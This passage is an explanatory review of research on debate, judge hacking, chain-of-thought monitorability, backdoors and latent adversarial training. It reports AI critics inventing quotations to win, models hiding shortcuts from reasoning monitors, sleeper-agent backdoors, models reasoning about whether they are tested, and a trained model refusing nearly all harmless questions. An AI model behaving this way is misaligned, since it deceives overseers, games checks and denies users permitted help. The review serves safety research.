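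The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the team weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. Letting the generator reply offset much of the damage. Kenton and colleagues think the players will probably manipulate the judge by default unless they are restricted. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

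In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps. They tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles, without training the models. Debate helped three pairs and made no difference to the other two. In the three pairs it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on debate, a developer could measure whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks its objections. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, as in the experiment with stories.

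### People as judges, and questions without known answers

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 participants in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Participants had only two answers to choose from, so 57.6% is still not much better than guessing. When groups of participants cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

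Models did less well as judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. This makes debate harder to use for training, which needs far more judgements than people can supply.

All of these experiments used questions with a known answer, even if the judge didn't know it. There is less evidence about tasks with no answer key, such as writing research plans or policy advice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models on such tasks with a single judge and no opponent. When the judge reasoned before scoring, the trained models earned very high scores by learning to write text that fools judges. The same text also scored well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark that uses a model as judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026)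 found that judges with no special training were easy to exploit even in school mathematics, where the answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions.

These results show why a judge needs help, but not that a critic would provide enough. Kenton and colleagues call the move to tasks without checkable answers the most important open question about their method. In mathematics, a calculation eventually exposes a false objection, but when the dispute is about whether a research plan is promising, the judge may be unable to tell a correct critic from a merely persuasive one.

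### Whether the checkable reason is the real one

Suppose a model has memorised that 17 × 24 is 408. When asked to explain its answer, it writes that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the sum is 408. The explanation is legible, because anyone can check each step, but it is not faithful, because the model did not use those steps to produce the answer.

This hardly matters in mathematics, because the proof can be checked anyway. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legibility from explaining a model's reasoning, and argue that correctness matters more when the stakes are high.

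That is reasonable for proofs but less so for decisions. Suppose an agent screening job applications rejects someone because of the school they attended, but reports that the application lacks a required certificate. The certificate is missing, so the reason passes any check. But if the applicant sends it, the agent will still reject them. A faithful explanation would have shown the employer what needed to change. The stated reasons in a proof guarantee its conclusion, whereas most decisions depend on weighing many considerations, and a model's explanation can omit some of them.

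A prover-verifier game rewards the prover for a convincing text with the right answer, whether or not the text gives the real reason for that answer. Kim and Lee's translator is a clear example, since it starts from the solver's answer and is trained to write a convincing case for it. They call the translator "faithful" and report a score of 99.8%, but the score measures only whether its final answer matched the solver's. A stronger test of faithfulness would change the stated reason and check whether the decision changed too, as with the missing certificate.

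Debate produces even less faithful explanations. When two copies of one model have to defend opposite answers, at least one is arguing against the answer the model would have given by itself. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, because conceding lost reward. Both players also reasoned privately before writing, and the judge never saw that reasoning.

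A critic could in principle attack a false reason as well as a false answer. In the hiring case, a critic that is a copy of the agent might detect that the school was decisive and report it. But the judge could not confirm this from the argument alone, and a critic rewarded for winning would make the same accusation when it was false. Someone would have to rerun the application with a different school to check.

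## When training hides a fault instead of removing it

Suppose the employer in the hiring example finds out that the screening agent considers an applicant's school, and retrains it with a penalty whenever it mentions a school in its reasons. The agent might stop considering schools, or it might keep considering them without mentioning them. Either change would end the penalties.

Any training against a judge can hide a fault instead of removing it, because the judge can only penalise the faults it detects. A model can avoid the penalty by losing the fault, by behaving well whenever it recognises a test, or by no longer showing the fault where the judge checks. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, because a hidden fault can earn at least as much reward as no fault.

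### Why hiding can pay better

A hypothetical coding agent writes programs that have to pass a set of checks. Honest work passes 60% of the time. A shortcut, such as a program that only returns the checks' expected answers, always passes but is useless to the customer. The agent earns 1 point for passing and loses 1 if the judge notices a shortcut. The judge reads only the agent's written reasoning.

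| What the agent learns to do | Average reward in training | Shortcuts the judge sees | Shortcuts in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shortcuts and discuss them | 0 | All | On every task |
| Work honestly everywhere | 0.6 | None | None |
| Work honestly only when it recognises training or a test | 0.6 | None | On every task |
| Take shortcuts without mentioning them | 1.0 | None | On every task |

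The silent shortcut gets the highest reward because it still passes the checks and is no longer penalised, so training would favour it over honest work.

A better judge could change that. If it caught silent shortcuts with probability q, their average reward would be 1 − q, and honest work would receive more once q was above 0.4. With a penalty of 4 instead of 1, catching just over 10% would be enough. But a larger penalty can't discourage a kind of shortcut that the judge never catches, and it widens the reward gap between caught and missed shortcuts, which increases the pressure towards the missed ones.

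In a real training run, nobody knows these payoffs in advance. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) notes that discussion of how traits spread during training is mostly qualitative, and introduces a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common.

### A planted fault

Researchers can study concealment most directly by planting a fault, called a backdoor, so that they know what triggers it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built language models that behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. They found that adversarial training, meant to remove the backdoor, could instead teach the models to recognise their trigger better. The models then behaved well on the red team's prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training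 Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe this as adversarial training strengthening the backdoor.

Suppose a model misbehaves on every prompt that contains a particular trigger, and also on 5% of other prompts because it mistakes something in them for the trigger. A red team that doesn't know the trigger finds only the second kind of failure. Training on those failures could weaken the harmful behaviour, or it could teach the model to recognise the trigger more precisely. In the second case, the failure rate in tests falls from 5% to zero, but the model still misbehaves whenever the trigger is present.

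The experiment shows that adversarial training can leave a fault in place and make it harder to find. Because the researchers installed both the fault and its trigger, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces faults like this.

In ordinary training, the equivalent of a trigger would be any sign that distinguishes real use from a test. OpenAI has reported an increase in what it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes beyond the scenario the model is in. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. Metagaming does no harm by itself, but a model would need it to get around safeguards, and OpenAI warns that it may not stay visible in the chain of thought. A model that thinks about being tested may still behave the same way outside tests, so these observations show only that it could tell tests from real use.

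### Penalties on written reasoning

A judge that reads the chain of thought can catch shortcuts that aren't apparent from the finished work. However, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that if training punishes only explicit reasoning about cheating while the task still rewards cheating, models learn to cheat in ways that a monitor reading their reasoning misses. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post critical of the company, summarises the result, which corresponds to the last row of the table above.

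Something similar happened at Google by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

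If the 26% increase reflects real shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a 10% improvement while the problem grew by a quarter. (The 61% drop is larger because it counts words, not shortcuts.)

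In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model's talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The penalized model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so the monitor had become less reliable but not useless.

### Keeping reasoning out of the reward

Some laboratories have concluded that developers should read a model's reasoning but not reward or penalise it. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues also warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile, and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Prover-verifier games deliberately reward explanations, so they fit the rule against rewarding reasoning only if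 the explanation is separate from the model's reasoning.

The drawback is that developers give up a source of training signal. In the coding example, an agent that openly discusses its shortcuts would earn 1 instead of 0, because the judge is no longer allowed to penalise what it reads. Training would then reinforce the shortcuts, although they would stay visible. The developer could use what the monitor finds to repair the checks so that shortcuts no longer pass. That takes more work than adding a penalty, and for some tasks nobody knows how to write a check that can't be cheated.

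Written reasoning may also become less informative even if developers leave it alone. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make monitoring harder: solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and some changes of architecture improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The team concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

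Both abilities are imperfect proxies, since a model that can control its reasoning may not do so in practice. Developers also may not know how much control a model has. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any other current model, and that nobody noticed this at first because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist when the model came out.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding the reasoning after all, but without involving a monitor. Their reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the model's output:

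information = uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning − uncertainty after reading it

If the screening agent accepts half of all applicants, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about each decision. Reasoning that lets the reader predict every decision carries one bit of information per decision. If the reader can predict 90% of decisions, with errors equally likely in both directions, the reasoning carries about 0.53 bits. If the reader still predicts no better than chance, the reasoning carries none.

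Bakker and Anwar tested this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one after compression, one after training against a monitor, and one after fine-tuning on synthetic documents. All three became easier to monitor. In models without this damage, monitors also got better at predicting unsafe responses. The results suggest that a blanket ban on rewarding reasoning may be too strict, and that the danger is in rewarding it for looking innocent.

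Informative reasoning can still be unfaithful. If the screening agent wrote "missing certificate" before every rejection, a reader could predict every decision and still be wrong about the cause.

### Attacking the activations

Latent adversarial training is meant to remove a fault without first finding its trigger. A trigger can affect a model's output only by changing its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt. An attacker that can change those numbers directly might produce the same internal state without knowing the trigger.

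Sheshadri and colleagues treat the model as two parts. The first, f, turns a prompt x into activations, and the second, g, turns the activations into a reply. Each training prompt comes with a desirable reply y and an undesirable reply ỹ. The attacker looks for a change δ to the activations that makes the undesirable reply as likely as possible:

minimise over δ, with the length of δ at most ε:  L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ )

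The defender then adjusts the model's weights θ to make the desirable reply likely in spite of that change:

minimise over θ:  average of L( g(f(x) + δ), y )

L is the loss on the reply in question. This method is close to the adversarial training used for image classifiers, but the attacker changes the model's internal activations instead of pixels. It also aims for a particular kind of bad reply, whereas the image attacker only tried to make the right answer less likely. The attacker again searches by projected gradient descent. Sheshadri and colleagues usually let it alter four evenly spaced layers, and only at the positions of the prompt.

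Gradients work well for this search because activations, unlike words, can change by any small amount. On Llama 2 7B, the method needed less than 1/700 as many passes through the network as a defence that searches for adversarial text. It matched or outperformed that defence on all but one measure of robustness and general ability.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on planted faults, using five models that another team had trained to give harmful help whenever a secret keyword appeared. They assumed that a developer knows roughly what the bad behaviour looks like but doesn't know the keyword. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the models to prefer harmless replies to harmful ones, and a second version added the attacks on activations. The table gives the results for four of the models. A separate model scored the replies for safety, and higher scores are safer.

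| Model | Before fine-tuning, with keyword | Ordinary fine-tuning, with keyword | With attacks on activations, with keyword | With attacks on activations, no keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| B | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| C | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| D | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Ordinary fine-tuning hardly helped model C and left the others with negative scores. It embedded the fault more strongly in the fifth model. Adding the attacks on activations greatly improved every model, but the keyword still lowered the score in all four rows, most for model C.

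These tests also used only the original keywords. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) proves that training a backdoor into a model inevitably creates alternative triggers, which look different from the original but activate the same fault. It also found that defences that remove the original trigger often leave the backdoor intact. This supports working on the activations, as Sheshadri and colleagues do, but it also means that a good score on the original keyword doesn't prove that the fault is gone.

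Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem Hubinger and colleagues raised. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they didn't test the method on Hubinger and colleagues' models, and none of the models they did test had more than 10 billion weights. The attacker also needs examples of roughly the right bad behaviour, so examples of harmful conversation might do little against a backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code.

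### How easily a removed ability comes back

Retraining is another way to tell suppression from removal, because a removed ability should be slow to return. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model to forget potentially dangerous biology. With one standard method, its score on a multiple-choice test fell from 62.5% to 37.4%, where guessing would give 25%. They then trained it for at most 20 steps on a single pair of examples from the forgotten material, and the score rose to 63.0%. Two examples can't teach the answers to a whole test, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

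Adding attacks on activations to the same method lowered the score further, to 26.9%, and retraining raised it only to 55.4%. Across two methods and two subjects, retraining restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without these attacks and 59.9% with them. The attacks made the knowledge harder to recover, but most of it remained.

Sheshadri and colleagues accordingly say that their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that latent adversarial training removes the circuitry behind a behaviour.

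### The cost in refusals

When Liu and colleagues compared latent adversarial training with Self-RedTeam, the latent method left Llama 3.1 8B answering only 0.4% of harmless XSTest questions, down from 92.4% before this training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. In Sheshadri and colleagues' own test of the method, however, the slightly older Llama 3 8B still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests.

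The two teams used different questions and slightly different Llama models, but those differences hardly seem enough to explain such a gap. The settings may explain more of it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the method is hard to tune and that the data, layers and perturbation size chosen all affect the result. Liu and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own system and may have spent less effort tuning it. A model that refuses practically everything looks more like the result of bad settings than an unavoidable effect of the method.

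There is still reason to expect the defender to refuse some harmless requests. When developers use the method against jailbreaks, the defender has to refuse at every point within distance ε of a harmful request's activations, even if a harmless request's activations also fall within that distance. Questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, are likely to be the closest. Increasing ε covers more attacks that nobody has thought of, but also more of these questions. Sheshadri and colleagues counteract this by including ordinary conversations in the training.

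### Looking for hidden faults directly

Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, could in principle show whether a fault is still there. As of late 2026, they work best when researchers already know what to look for. Abad and colleagues located a backdoor in a model's activations by comparing clean inputs with triggered ones, which requires a working trigger. Wang and colleagues traced the Go program KataGo's misjudgement of rings to particular layers only after an attacker had revealed the fault.

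Probes have a similar limitation. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts something about its behaviour, such as whether its response will be unsafe. Bakker and Anwar found that their training made such predictions more accurate. But developers usually train a probe on labelled examples of the behaviour, and they have no examples of a fault that has never appeared.

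OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that developers may be able to monitor a model through its actions or activations, but that the company has so far also relied on the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. Monitorability is a core part of OpenAI's safety cases, its arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. If the chain of thought becomes less informative, as OpenAI expects, those arguments will have to depend more on actions and activations.
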